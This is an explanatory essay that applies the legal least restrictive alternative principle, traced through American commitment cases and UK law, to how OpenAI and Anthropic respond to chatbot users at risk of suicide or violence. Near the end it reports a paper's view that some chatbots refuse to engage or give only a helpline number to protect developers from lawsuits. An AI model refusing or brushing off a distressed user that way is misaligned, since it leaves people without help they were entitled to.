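# The least restrictive alternative principle and AI responses to users at risk

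## What the least restrictive alternative principle requires

The least restrictive alternative principle requires anyone who overrides another person's freedom to prevent harm to use the least restrictive measure that would prevent it. American judges developed the rule in constitutional cases and extended it to psychiatric hospitals in the 1960s. Mental health law in England and Wales has its own version, and European human rights law includes the same idea in a broader test. Companies that run AI chatbots now face the kind of choice that gave rise to the rule.

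Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, without mentioning a method or a time. The model could respond with concern and keep talking, with or without giving the number of a crisis line. It could decline to discuss methods. The company behind it could end the conversation or lock the account. It could also have a staff member read the exchange before anyone does anything more, which is called human review. Someone could call a relative. The most drastic option is a police referral, in which the company reports the user to law enforcement on its own initiative, and officers might then take the user to a hospital. These steps differ in restrictiveness, meaning how much they limit what a person can do, know, keep private or undo. They also differ in how likely they are to keep the user alive, and a more restrictive step is not necessarily more likely to do so. The company cannot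 tell from one message whether the user will act tonight or is describing a feeling that has come and gone for years.

### The American cases

*Protecting Liberty Interests* (1984), a note in the Vermont Law Review, recounts that American courts had long used the idea against state laws that burdened commerce. The classic statement is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960). Arkansas required every teacher in a state school or college to file a sworn list each year of all the organisations they had joined or regularly paid into over the previous five years. The law threatened members of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, among others. B. T. Shelton, who had worked for the Little Rock schools for twenty-five years, refused to file the list and lost his job. The Court struck the law down. It accepted that Arkansas had a legitimate reason to check that its teachers were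 fit to teach, but ruled that a government may not broadly stifle basic liberties "when the end can be more narrowly achieved".

Shelton's case concerned freedom of association, not confinement. The judges also disagreed about what kind of rule they were applying. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling, accepted that the existence of a less restrictive means is relevant, but he denied that this was a special doctrine because courts consider alternatives whenever they ask whether a measure is reasonable. In every later version of the principle, it has remained an open question whether the less restrictive option is one factor to weigh or a condition to satisfy.

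Bazelon (1966), in *Lake v. Cameron*, applied the idea to psychiatry. David Bazelon was chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In 1962, a policeman found Catherine Lake, who was sixty, wandering in the city. Psychiatrists diagnosed a form of dementia, and a court committed her to Saint Elizabeths, a public mental hospital with about 8,000 patients. A psychiatrist testified at a later hearing that she posed no danger to others and would not hurt herself on purpose. But she wandered, and had once gone missing for about 32 hours. The psychiatrist had no objection to her being in a nursing home.

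A new statute for the District allowed a court to order hospitalisation or "any other alternative course of treatment". Bazelon concluded that people who are a danger only to themselves must not lose more liberty than their protection requires. By five votes to four, the judges sent the case back so that the lower court could look for a less restrictive alternative to the hospital. The ruling was narrower than the case's reputation suggests. It rested on a local statute and ordered a search, not a release, and the majority expressly declined to decide what would follow if the search found nothing. Warren Burger, a future Chief Justice of the United States, objected in dissent that courts are not equipped to survey a city's welfare services. He added that Lake had asked to be released, not transferred.

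Three years later Bazelon (1969), in *Covington v. Harris*, extended the duty to life inside the hospital. James Covington had served fourteen years for murder. Soon after his release prosecutors charged him with another, doctors found him unfit to stand trial, and Saint Elizabeths kept him in its maximum security pavilion for the next ten years. By all accounts he was a model patient, and his doctor recommended moving him to a freer ward, but the acting superintendent refused. Bazelon saw little sense in guarding against needless restriction when a patient is committed but not afterwards. He held that any restriction beyond those that hospitalisation itself entails needs its own justification, and that the hospital had to show it had considered its other wards and found them inadequate. He now based the principle on the nature of commitment as well as on the statute. The court still left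 the hospital considerable discretion, since judges would ask only whether its decision was "permissible and reasonable" on the relevant information. Covington won a fuller hearing, with no promise of a transfer.

The Supreme Court addressed the subject in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), whose facts Ferleger recounts in *The Evolution of Disability Rights Litigation (and some stories)*. Kenneth Donaldson was visiting his parents in Florida in 1956 when he told them that a neighbour back in Philadelphia might be poisoning his food. His father petitioned a court, which committed Donaldson. He spent fifteen years, untreated, on a ward where one doctor, an obstetrician, covered more than a thousand men. Staff refused his repeated requests to leave for a friend's home or a halfway house. The justices held unanimously that a state may not confine "without more" a person who is not dangerous and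 can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends.

Accounts differ on what else the case decided. Ferleger lists treatment in the least restrictive setting among its holdings. *Protecting Liberty Interests* more cautiously says that the Court, by citing *Shelton*, implied that the analysis might apply but did not define a standard. The cautious reading is better, given what the same Court did seven years later.

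That case was *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982). Nicholas Romeo, a man with a severe intellectual disability, lived in Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania state institution. His suit alleged that he had suffered at least sixty-three injuries there and that, after the suit began, staff had shackled him to a bed or chair for long periods every day for over a year. The appeals court wanted the institution to show that it had used the least restrictive method of handling him. The Supreme Court agreed that Romeo had rights to safety, freedom from undue restraint, and enough training to secure both. But it replaced the appeals court's test with a much weaker one, under which courts should presume a decision valid if a qualified professional exercised judgment in making it.

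Appelbaum (1999), in *Least Restrictive Alternative Revisited*, judged that this decision "pulled the rug out from under" any constitutional right to the least restrictive setting. The question remained partly open because Romeo's lawyer had conceded that his client could never leave the institution, and some lower courts continued to find support for the right in the decision. Romeo did later move to a community residence. *Protecting Liberty Interests* objects to trusting professionals because professional judgment, without court oversight, kept Donaldson confined for fifteen years.

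The idea returned through a statute in *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999). Two women with intellectual disabilities and psychiatric diagnoses, known as L.C. and E.W., had voluntarily entered a Georgia state hospital. L.C.'s treatment team agreed in May 1993 that a community facility could meet her needs, but she waited nearly three more years for a place. The women sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, whose regulations tell public bodies to provide services in "the most integrated setting appropriate". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg held for the majority that needless isolation in an institution is a form of discrimination. Writing for only four justices, she then limited what states must do. A state need not "fundamentally alter" its services, and it complies if it has a reasonable programme of community care with a waiting list that moves at a reasonable pace. It may normally rely on its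 own professionals to decide who is ready to leave. L.C. therefore had a right to fair access to the services Georgia already ran. That right came from disability law, so the decision left *Youngberg* unchanged.

### England and Wales, and the European test

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 contains a version of the principle. The Act governs decisions made by others for people in England and Wales who lack capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under section 1(6), anyone acting on such a person's behalf must first have regard to whether the purpose can be "as effectively achieved" in a way that restricts the person's rights and freedom of action less. A carer therefore has to consider a less restrictive option only if it would work as well, and even then has no absolute duty to choose it, because a separate duty to act in the person's best interests governs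 the final choice.

The UK Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025) amends a different body of law, on detention and treatment for mental disorder, under which a patient can have full capacity and still lose their liberty. Its first section names four principles that the official code of practice must contain. One is "least restriction", which means keeping limits on liberty to a minimum "so far as consistent with patient wellbeing and safety and public safety". The four principles will replace a list that Parliament added to the Mental Health Act 1983 in 2007, in which minimising restrictions, the patient's safety and public safety are separate items. The new wording calls for minimising restrictions only as far as safety allows.

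That section is not in force. A few other parts of the Act took effect automatically in February 2026, two months after it passed, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*, a specialist legal page, gives no timeframe for the other changes. Ministers brought two more sections into force in April 2026. Camden Council's *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025* tells practitioners to expect no substantial changes before 2027. Until then, they work under the 1983 Act and its existing code.

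Courts elsewhere in Europe, and British courts in human rights cases, reach similar ground by asking whether a restriction on a right is proportionate. Proportionality is a legal test with several steps, which a court takes in order once it has found that the restriction has a basis in law:

1. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim, such as protecting life.
2. It must be suitable, meaning that it can contribute to that aim at all.
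3. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim.
4. Its cost to the person must not be excessive for the good it does.

The third step is the least restrictive alternative principle under another name. The European Court of Human Rights applied it in *Witold Litwa v. Poland* (2000). Post office staff had complained that Litwa, who had very poor sight, was drunk and offensive. Police took him to a sobering-up centre, which held him for six and a half hours. Polish law also allowed the officers to take him home or to a public care facility. The Court found a breach of his right to liberty because nobody had considered either option.

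The fourth step has no clear counterpart in the American commitment cases, and a measure can fail it after passing the other three. If reading every private message in a country were the only way to find a handful of people at risk, it would be necessary in the technical sense, but a court could still call it excessive.

### The parts of the principle

Together, these sources contain six requirements. An intervention can fail one and meet the others, and most disagreements about a particular case are about one of them.

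The interference needs a legitimate aim. American law recognises two for confinement, which Rogers (2023) sets out for the US Congress in *Involuntary Civil Commitment*. One is to care for people who cannot look after themselves (*parens patriae*), and the other is to keep the public safe under the state's police power. In the chatbot case, preventing the user's death is clearly a legitimate aim. But a step that only protects the company from a lawsuit or bad publicity cannot be justified by the user's safety. Locking the account may be such a step, because it ends the company's involvement without necessarily helping the user.

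There must also be a real risk. The detention criteria in the Mental Health Act 2025, which are also not yet in force, will require clinicians to weigh the "nature, degree and likelihood of the harm". Likelihood is easy to misjudge when the evidence is thin. Covington's doctor, for example, withdrew support for his transfer after Covington reported that another patient had stolen money from him. Staff searched the other patient and found five dollars, some pills and a pink liquid. Covington's medicine was a pink liquid, but so were other medicines on the ward, nobody analysed this one, and Covington testified that he always had to swallow his in front of an attendant. The doctor still inferred that the two men had been dealing in drugs and money, and that Covington would break more rules on a freer ward. Bazelon also worried that if a hospital considered only danger and never what confinement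 does to the patient, the balance "would inevitably resolve all doubts against greater freedom". A company that flags users from their words alone constantly has to make inferences from similarly thin evidence, and some of the people it flags will not be at risk.

The principle next requires a list of options. Lake's case had looked like a choice between the hospital and the street. Bazelon told the lower court to consider an identity card that would let the police bring her home, visiting nurses, day care, foster care, home health aides and welfare payments for private care. He also told it to make every effort to find something that she "might be willing to accept". Without such a list, nobody can say that the chosen step was the least restrictive, because there is nothing to compare it with. A company whose procedures offer only a standard message and a call to the police is in the same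 position as the court that first heard Lake's case.

A step counts as an alternative only if it meets an effectiveness threshold, the minimum level of protection it must provide. This is why "least restrictive" does not mean "do least". Burger thought the identity card "a piece of unmitigated folly" for Lake, a confused woman who had already been molested on the street. When the case went back, the trial judge largely agreed. Walsh (1967), in *Lake v. Cameron*, found on the medical evidence that Lake needed constant supervision for her own safety. That finding ruled out the card, day care, neighbours and part-time help from social workers, because none of them would have protected her.

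The same reasoning applies to the chatbot user. If the user has described a method and a time an hour away, a kind reply and a phone number may well fall below the threshold, and the least restrictive alternative could then be a highly restrictive one. The principle can support a graduated response, in which steps are ordered by restrictiveness and rules set which to use at each level of risk. A user in immediate danger may start near the top, because the principle doesn't require anyone to try less restrictive steps first and wait for them to fail. Romeo's case also supports this, since he had a right to protection from injury as well as a right to be free of shackles. An institution that had unshackled him and done nothing else to protect him would have breached the first right.

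The sources disagree on how effective a less restrictive option must be. Under the Mental Capacity Act, it has to be as effective as the more restrictive one. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), Lord Reed asked whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective", which allows some loss of protection in exchange for more freedom. Requiring equal effectiveness means that any small advantage in safety will justify the most restrictive option, so the principle rarely constrains anybody. Under Lord Reed's test, someone has to decide how much additional risk of death is acceptable, and few institutions will want to specify a figure.

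Options that pass the threshold must then be ranked by restrictiveness, which judges have found less obvious than it sounds. Burger argued that a rest home with a pleasant name would confine Lake just as much as the hospital did. In Covington's case, Bazelon wanted the record to show the actual conditions, including the locked doors, the walled yard and the few minutes allowed for visits. A court can use such conditions to rank two wards because the wards restrict the same freedoms to different degrees. Human review and a locked account are harder to rank because the first reduces the user's privacy and the second cuts off access to the conversation, and users may differ about which they mind more. Bazelon's list gave some weight to Lake's own preference, which suggests that the ranking should reflect the affected person's view, at least where it can be found out.

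The last part is the burden of proof. The trial court had left it to Lake to show that other facilities existed. Bazelon reversed this because Lake "does not know and lacks the means to ascertain" what was available, while the government knew or could find out. The hospital likewise owed Covington an account of its reasons. The Supreme Court later raised the standard of evidence for commitment too. Rogers explains that since 1979 a state has had to prove its case by "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than the balance of probabilities required in an ordinary civil claim. The 2025 Act makes a small change in the same direction by taking the burden off patients who ask a tribunal to end a guardianship. Bazelon's reason applies fairly well to chatbots, because a user has no way of knowing what tools a company has built, what it tested, or which gentler step it passed over.

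### Alternatives that nobody has built

The principle requires choosing the least restrictive adequate option, so it is much less useful when only one adequate option exists. Once Walsh had ruled out part-time help, the only alternative to the hospital was another place that could watch Lake around the clock. A hospital employee who had studied this specific question found none. The city's home for the aged did not accept patients who might wander off, since it had no power to keep them in. The health department had no suitable facility, and public assistance would not cover a private nursing home with enough supervision. One welfare official said that people with similar diagnoses were living in nursing and foster homes at public expense, but she spoke in general terms and Walsh gave her evidence little weight. "While this inquiry has shown the need," he wrote, "it has not shown the availability."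 Lake stayed in the hospital even though she had won the leading case on less restrictive care.

Appelbaum treats this as the doctrine's persistent weakness. The doctrine was easy to apply where community facilities existed to receive patients. Where a state had not created them, a court could honour the right only by ordering the state to change its spending, which in the American system is for legislatures to decide. Some judges in the 1970s gave such orders. The Supreme Court resisted, first in a 1981 case about Pennhurst, where it refused to read a federal statute as creating a right to community treatment, and then in *Youngberg*. In *Olmstead*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that nobody may compel a state to set up community treatment "where none exists". The majority's position was less clear, but Appelbaum expected the decision to produce few new services.

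The record is occasionally a little better than that. After *Youngberg*, a federal court in North Dakota read the right as extending only as far as professional judgment supported it, but still ordered the state to build up a full range of services, including community residences. More often, the alternatives have come from governments that decided to pay for them. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Major expansion of community mental health support across England* (2026) announced £343 million for 159 mental health centres, which are to offer earlier local support and crisis care outside emergency departments. Once ministers bring the relevant part into force, the 2025 Act will also require health boards and local authorities in England to seek to meet the needs of autistic people and people with learning disabilities without detaining them. Duties like this address the weakness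 directly because they apply before anyone has to choose among the available alternatives.

Georgia could plead a limited budget and a large population with competing needs. A chatbot company can also plead cost, and it does not control whether a crisis line has someone free to answer. But it does decide whether a trained person is available to talk to a user, whether a user can name in advance a friend to contact, and whether there are any options between an automated message and the police. If a company says that police referral was the least restrictive option available, it is fair to ask why it provided so few others.

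### From states to companies

The rules in these cases and statutes bind governments, public bodies, and the clinicians and carers who act under mental health and capacity law. They do not bind a private AI company deciding how to respond to a user. The due process clauses of the US Constitution restrain government, the disability law in *Olmstead* applied to a public service, and a chatbot company has no power to commit anyone. Judging such a company by the principle is therefore an argument by analogy, unless a legislature makes the principle binding. The laws now emerging for chatbots are a separate subject.

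Britain recently extended rules of this kind to some private bodies. Hempsons' *Additional sections of the Mental Health Act 2025 are now in force* reports that, since April 2026, certain private care providers count as performing a public function under the Human Rights Act, so they must respect patients' rights as a public hospital would. Parliament had to legislate for this, and for hospital patients the rule covers only treatment or assessment that a National Health Service body arranges or pays for. It does not cover a company that sells a chatbot subscription.

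The analogy is stronger for some steps than for others. A user can close the window, and a company that ends a conversation has withdrawn a service, which private businesses may usually do. Neither situation is much like confinement in a locked ward. Disclosure is closer to the original cases, because the user cannot undo it and may not learn of it until someone arrives at the door. A company has no duty to consider less restrictive options when it decides to call the police, but the officers and doctors who then deal with the user do, because they fall under public law.

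## What AI companies do when a user seems to be in danger

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described how it handles a worrying message, from the first automated check to a ban or a notice to someone the user knows. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a shorter range of steps. Both companies begin with the chatbot's reply, partly because of the number of people involved.

### How many users show signs of danger

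In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (an extreme and lasting rise in mood and energy), and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

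These small shares represent many people. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimated from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. The service has continued to grow, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites OpenAI's claim that it had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the shares have stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week now show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 700,000 show signs of psychosis or mania.

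The 0.15% figure covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out a user who only hints that life is not worth living. OpenAI's separate figure for messages, 0.05%, does include implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. The psychosis and mania figure excludes depression because OpenAI thought its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases.

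The figures are estimates that depend on a detection system, not counts of people in danger. OpenAI concedes that a system sensitive enough to be useful will also flag people who are not at risk. It compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The estimates are also more than a year old, and OpenAI warned at the time that they might change significantly as its methods improved.

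### Changes to the reply

The least restrictive step is to change what the model writes. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI had more than 170 clinicians write model answers, rate the chatbot's replies or advise on its approach. In one example the company published, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT's reply states plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers a breathing exercise, suggests a doctor or a trusted friend, gives the number of a crisis line and asks what feels most frightening. The user can ignore all of it and keep talking. Even at this level, the right step is not obvious, since clinicians who rated the same replies agreed on whether they were desirable only 71–77% of the time.

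Sometimes the user gets a different model from the one they picked. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), an automatic router was, as of October 2025, moving the parts of a conversation that showed acute distress to models the company considered better suited to them. Because the user did not ask for the switch, it is a restriction, though a slight one.

Both companies also display helpline details. On Claude's consumer service, a classifier (a small AI model) scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner listing local crisis services. Anthropic says the system also responds to people asking how to help someone else, and to fiction with strong themes of suicide. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the user can dismiss the banner for about two hours. Ignoring it does not affect the account, and the company sends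 nothing from the conversation to the helpline. The banner can also lead to a safety plan, a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The nonprofit Koko provides the plan, which takes about five minutes to fill in.

Anthropic says it would rather offer this support when nobody needs it than miss someone who does. That policy is sensible for a banner, since a novelist who sees one by mistake loses only a few seconds, but it would be a poor policy for locking accounts.

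ChatGPT may also suggest a break after a long session, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. Like a helpline banner, this suggestion is a nudge that steers the user's choice without blocking anything.

Withholding information does restrict the user. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show crisis resources instead. For violence, the company more often uses partial answers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the model should discuss violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive purposes but leave out operational details that could help someone carry it out. A partial answer is less restrictive than a refusal, since a student writing about a bombing still gets most of what they need. It also requires finer judgement from the model, and OpenAI admits that the line between harmless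 and harmful uses can be subtle.

### The limits announced in October 2026

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced tighter limits on violence and weapons content, which it said it would start introducing within weeks. The limits have quite different justifications depending on whom they affect.

Some restrictions apply to every user. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even where the detail is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker obtained weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did, even if the user has a good reason for asking. Users can still ask how an attack affected a community and how to spot warning signs.

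ChatGPT will also become more cautious with any information that could be misused when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not define these signs. The company said it was still working on how to recognise them reliably.

ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when they show no warning signs and the question looks harmless. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI is also working to treat everyone it predicts to be under 18 as cautiously as a user whose chats contain warning signs. The prediction is automatic, and age serves as a rough substitute for judging each user's capacity. Adults whom the system misclassifies can prove their age through an outside company, Persona, but doing so means giving up some privacy.

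The principle requires a real risk, which favours the limit based on warning signs because that limit responds to something the user has written. The rule on past attacks applies equally to a criminologist and a would-be attacker. OpenAI can answer that a rule for everyone doesn't require it to examine anyone's earlier chats, so users lose some knowledge but keep more privacy. The rule's effectiveness is more doubtful. A chatbot that gathers and compares the details of several attacks saves a planner some work, but if those details are easy to find online, withholding them may protect very few people.

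### Ending the chat

According to the October announcement, ChatGPT can also automatically end a conversation that shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Ending a single chat is fairly mild, since the user can evidently open another.

Claude can end chats too, but under nearly opposite instructions. Anthropic introduced the ability for persistently abusive conversations, partly because its tests had found a pattern of apparent distress in the model when users sought harmful content. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. It is not supposed to do so when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

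The policies don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can be fixated on violence without being about to commit it. But they imply different views of how continuing the conversation affects the user. OpenAI says it wants to intervene earlier, which makes sense if the conversation is feeding the fixation. If the model can still calm the user or direct them to help, Anthropic's rule makes more sense. Ending the chat removes that chance, but also the risk that the model will make things worse. Determining which policy protects more people would take evidence, and OpenAI's announcement gave no figures on how many chats it has ended or accounts it has paused.

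### From automated flag to human review

Heavier steps usually involve OpenAI's staff. OpenAI described the process in April 2026, focusing mainly on violence. It starts with automated systems that examine what users write and how they behave, including classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and tools that detect known harmful files. The company has also tried to make ChatGPT better at noticing patterns across a long conversation, or across several, when each message looks harmless by itself.

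Trained staff then assess what the systems flag. They look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system can detect a worrying phrase without identifying what the user meant. They may dismiss the case as low risk, find that it violates OpenAI's policies, or refer it for closer examination.

If a case suggests serious real-world harm, a smaller group investigates and rates the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI does not list the criteria in its public account. It says its criteria for contacting the police are flexible because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time. OpenAI resolves most cases without notifying a third party, often by banning the user. When staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies law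 enforcement.

Human review is hard to place in a graduated response because it is partly meant to protect users but also intrudes on them. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation can prevent a mistaken ban or an unnecessary notice. But the reviewer is a stranger reading what may be the most private thing the user has ever written, and OpenAI's description of its process for handling violence does not mention warning the user beforehand. The company limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the intrusion but does not remove it.

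A ban takes effect immediately. OpenAI may also disable the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal, and the company then reviews its decision. An appeal is a useful safeguard for a ban, which OpenAI can reverse, but it helps much less when a parent or police officer has already read a message.

Anthropic also lets banned users appeal, and those banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export or delete their data. The company reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received about 398,000 appeals and overturned about 42,000 bans. Users appealed only about one ban in thirty, and roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. These figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how often the company wrongly bans someone who seemed dangerous.

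### Telling a parent

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, with the teenager's permission, and can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. The parent cannot read the conversations. If automated systems and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or phone alert, giving only the information needed to keep the teenager safe.

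OpenAI is adding to the reasons it notifies parents. Since July 2026, it has also notified a linked parent when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on similar notices for paused accounts. In August, OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it was adding notices about eating disorders. The same announcement launched a version of the chatbot with stronger protections. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

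These notices may not arrive as parents expect. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, received none when they discussed suicidal thoughts on newly linked accounts. OpenAI disputes the findings.

A notice to a parent is more restrictive than anything that happens only between the user and the model, because the teenager cannot take it back and for some teenagers the parent is part of the problem. The teenager does at least have to agree to link accounts with the parent, whereas a user can be placed in the teen version without anyone's agreement.

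### Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults something similar, called Trusted Contact. The launch announcement and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe how it works:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, and OpenAI sends that person an invitation explaining the role.
2. The person must accept within a week. If they decline or do not answer, the feature stays off and the user can choose someone else.
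3. If automated monitoring detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of specially trained staff reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message includes no transcript or details of the chat.

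Several features of this design fit the least restrictive alternative principle well. The user chooses the contact in advance, and the contact learns only enough to act. The warning in the third step lets the user reach out on their own terms before the company does. OpenAI also promises that the conversation will not go to human reviewers as part of this process unless the user has received that warning.

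The same design limits the protection Trusted Contact can offer. An hour is too long for someone who intends to act in twenty minutes, and the contact may be asleep or at work when the message arrives. OpenAI says it is not an emergency service. A user can also remove the contact at any time, presumably including the hour after the warning. This keeps the arrangement voluntary, but it lets a person in crisis cancel a decision they made when they were well.

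A larger problem is that people may not know the feature exists. In September 2026 NPR reported that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a prompt about it. A producer who had never used ChatGPT set up a new account and was not told about it either. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it first answered that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

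Suggesting the feature during a crisis is poor timing, because the contact may take up to a week to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer it to all users before any emergency. People with experience of suicidal thoughts seem to agree. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, held focus groups with members of its peer support groups, who said it would help to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, was less sure that the feature would reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. She said that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and that a prompt from a chatbot may not overcome that belief.

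The lack of publicity is the easiest of these difficulties to fix. OpenAI could mention Trusted Contact when someone opens an account, and users who didn't want it could decline. Like Bazelon's instructions in Lake's case, Trusted Contact gives weight to what the person would accept, but only for users who know about it.

### Gaps in the range

If a suicidal adult has not named a contact, OpenAI's published steps are largely limited to ChatGPT's reply. ChatGPT can express concern, refuse to discuss methods, show a helpline and urge the person to seek emergency help, but the user has to make the call. That may be right for most people, since it leaves them in control, but it offers little to someone who needs more than a phone number. OpenAI's reviewers can read a conversation, but the company does not describe them talking to the user, and other organisations run the helplines.

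Companies do even less for users with psychosis or mania. OpenAI estimates that hundreds of thousands of people a week may show signs of these conditions, and it has trained ChatGPT to answer these users more carefully. But its Trusted Contact feature responds only to talk of suicide or self-harm, so someone who has had manic episodes cannot set it up to alert a sister when another seems to be starting.

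Claude has even fewer possible responses. Anthropic's suicide and self-harm protocol covers the model's replies and the banner, but does not provide for notifying a friend or relative. It mentions internal procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as a report from another user. Staff then consider how specific and imminent the risk is, but the protocol does not specify what they may do next. This approach protects privacy very well, but it gives a user in serious danger the same helpline details as a user writing a novel on the subject.

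Anthropic requires Claude users to be 18 or older because it considers younger people more vulnerable to harm from chatbots. If a user mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and the company disables the account once it has confirmed the user's age. A sixteen-year-old who reveals their age while describing suicidal thoughts could therefore lose access. OpenAI instead moves such a user to a restricted version, which is less restrictive than disabling the account but better only if that version is safe enough.

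Users specifically agree in advance to few of these steps. An adult can choose a trusted contact, and a teenager can agree to a parental link. Refusals, stricter settings, ended chats, bans and human review of suspected violence apply whether or not users would have chosen them. This is understandable for violence, because the person at risk is someone else and the user cannot consent on their behalf. But it does not explain why an adult who fears losing their temper cannot name a brother or therapist for OpenAI to contact. The police are the only outside party in OpenAI's published process for violence by adults.

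## The case for the lightest step that works

A company could adopt the least restrictive alternative principle as its rule for choosing among responses. One reason is respect for the user. Someone who describes suicidal thoughts to a chatbot has chosen whom to tell, and may have good reasons for not telling anyone else. The user may, for example, be afraid of the relative whom the company would contact. The principle lets the company act on its concern, but limits how far it can take decisions away from the user. People who disagree about whether a competent adult may refuse protection altogether can still accept the principle, because it does not settle that question.

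Starting with a light step also makes mistakes easier to correct. When a company flags someone who is not at risk, the harm depends almost entirely on what it does next. An unnecessary helpline banner takes up a few seconds of the user's time, but the company can't take back an unnecessary police visit. If the company starts with a conversation and then learns that the user is in more danger than it thought, it can take a stronger step at the next message. However, the user may act before sending another message, and a resulting death can't be undone.

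The remaining reason is that a user who feels dismissed may stop talking. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teenager who opens up about their distress for the first time and gets a standard helpline message. The teenager may take it as a brush-off and not try again. The paper also cites a survey of American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals to outside resources, and worried less about possible harms. This supports keeping the conversation going, but it hardly shows that users want only mild steps. The survey also excluded people who had avoided chatbots because they were worried about harms.

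### Proposals that come close

No published work appears to apply the doctrine by name to chatbot users at risk, although similar wording occurs in related areas. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for AI agents that use software tools, includes a template for finding the "least restrictive intervention" that prevents a harm, but its agents handle things like files and payments, not people in distress. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that parental control tools counted as a less restrictive alternative when American courts blocked child online safety laws, but there the phrase limits legislators rather than chatbots. *Safety Nudges* (2026) proposes nudges as an alternative to more restrictive safety measures and tests them with chatbot users for two weeks. Its nudges alert people to doubtful answers, so they address a danger from the chatbot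 rather than from the user's state of mind.

Three other proposals have more to offer, though none of them uses the doctrine's name.

Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to behave like community helpers, such as teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians who have learned to recognise the signs of a crisis, calm the person down and connect them with suitable support. The chatbot would ask directly about the level of risk and "respond proportionally". It would stay in the conversation before and during any referral, and work out a feasible next step with the user, such as trying a local peer-support group or rehearsing a call to a crisis line. It would also tell the user that trained people are more reliable than it is, and recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objected.

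The proposal covers only adults and older adolescents, and its authors have not tested it. Several of them work or worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for a company that sells suicide-prevention training. Their criticism of current practice is still useful. They think some chatbots refuse to engage because refusal protects the developer from lawsuits, an aim that cannot justify restricting a user. They also show that a helpline number is not always the mildest response. Giving the number takes nothing from the user if the chatbot keeps talking, but if it will say nothing else, the user loses what they came for.

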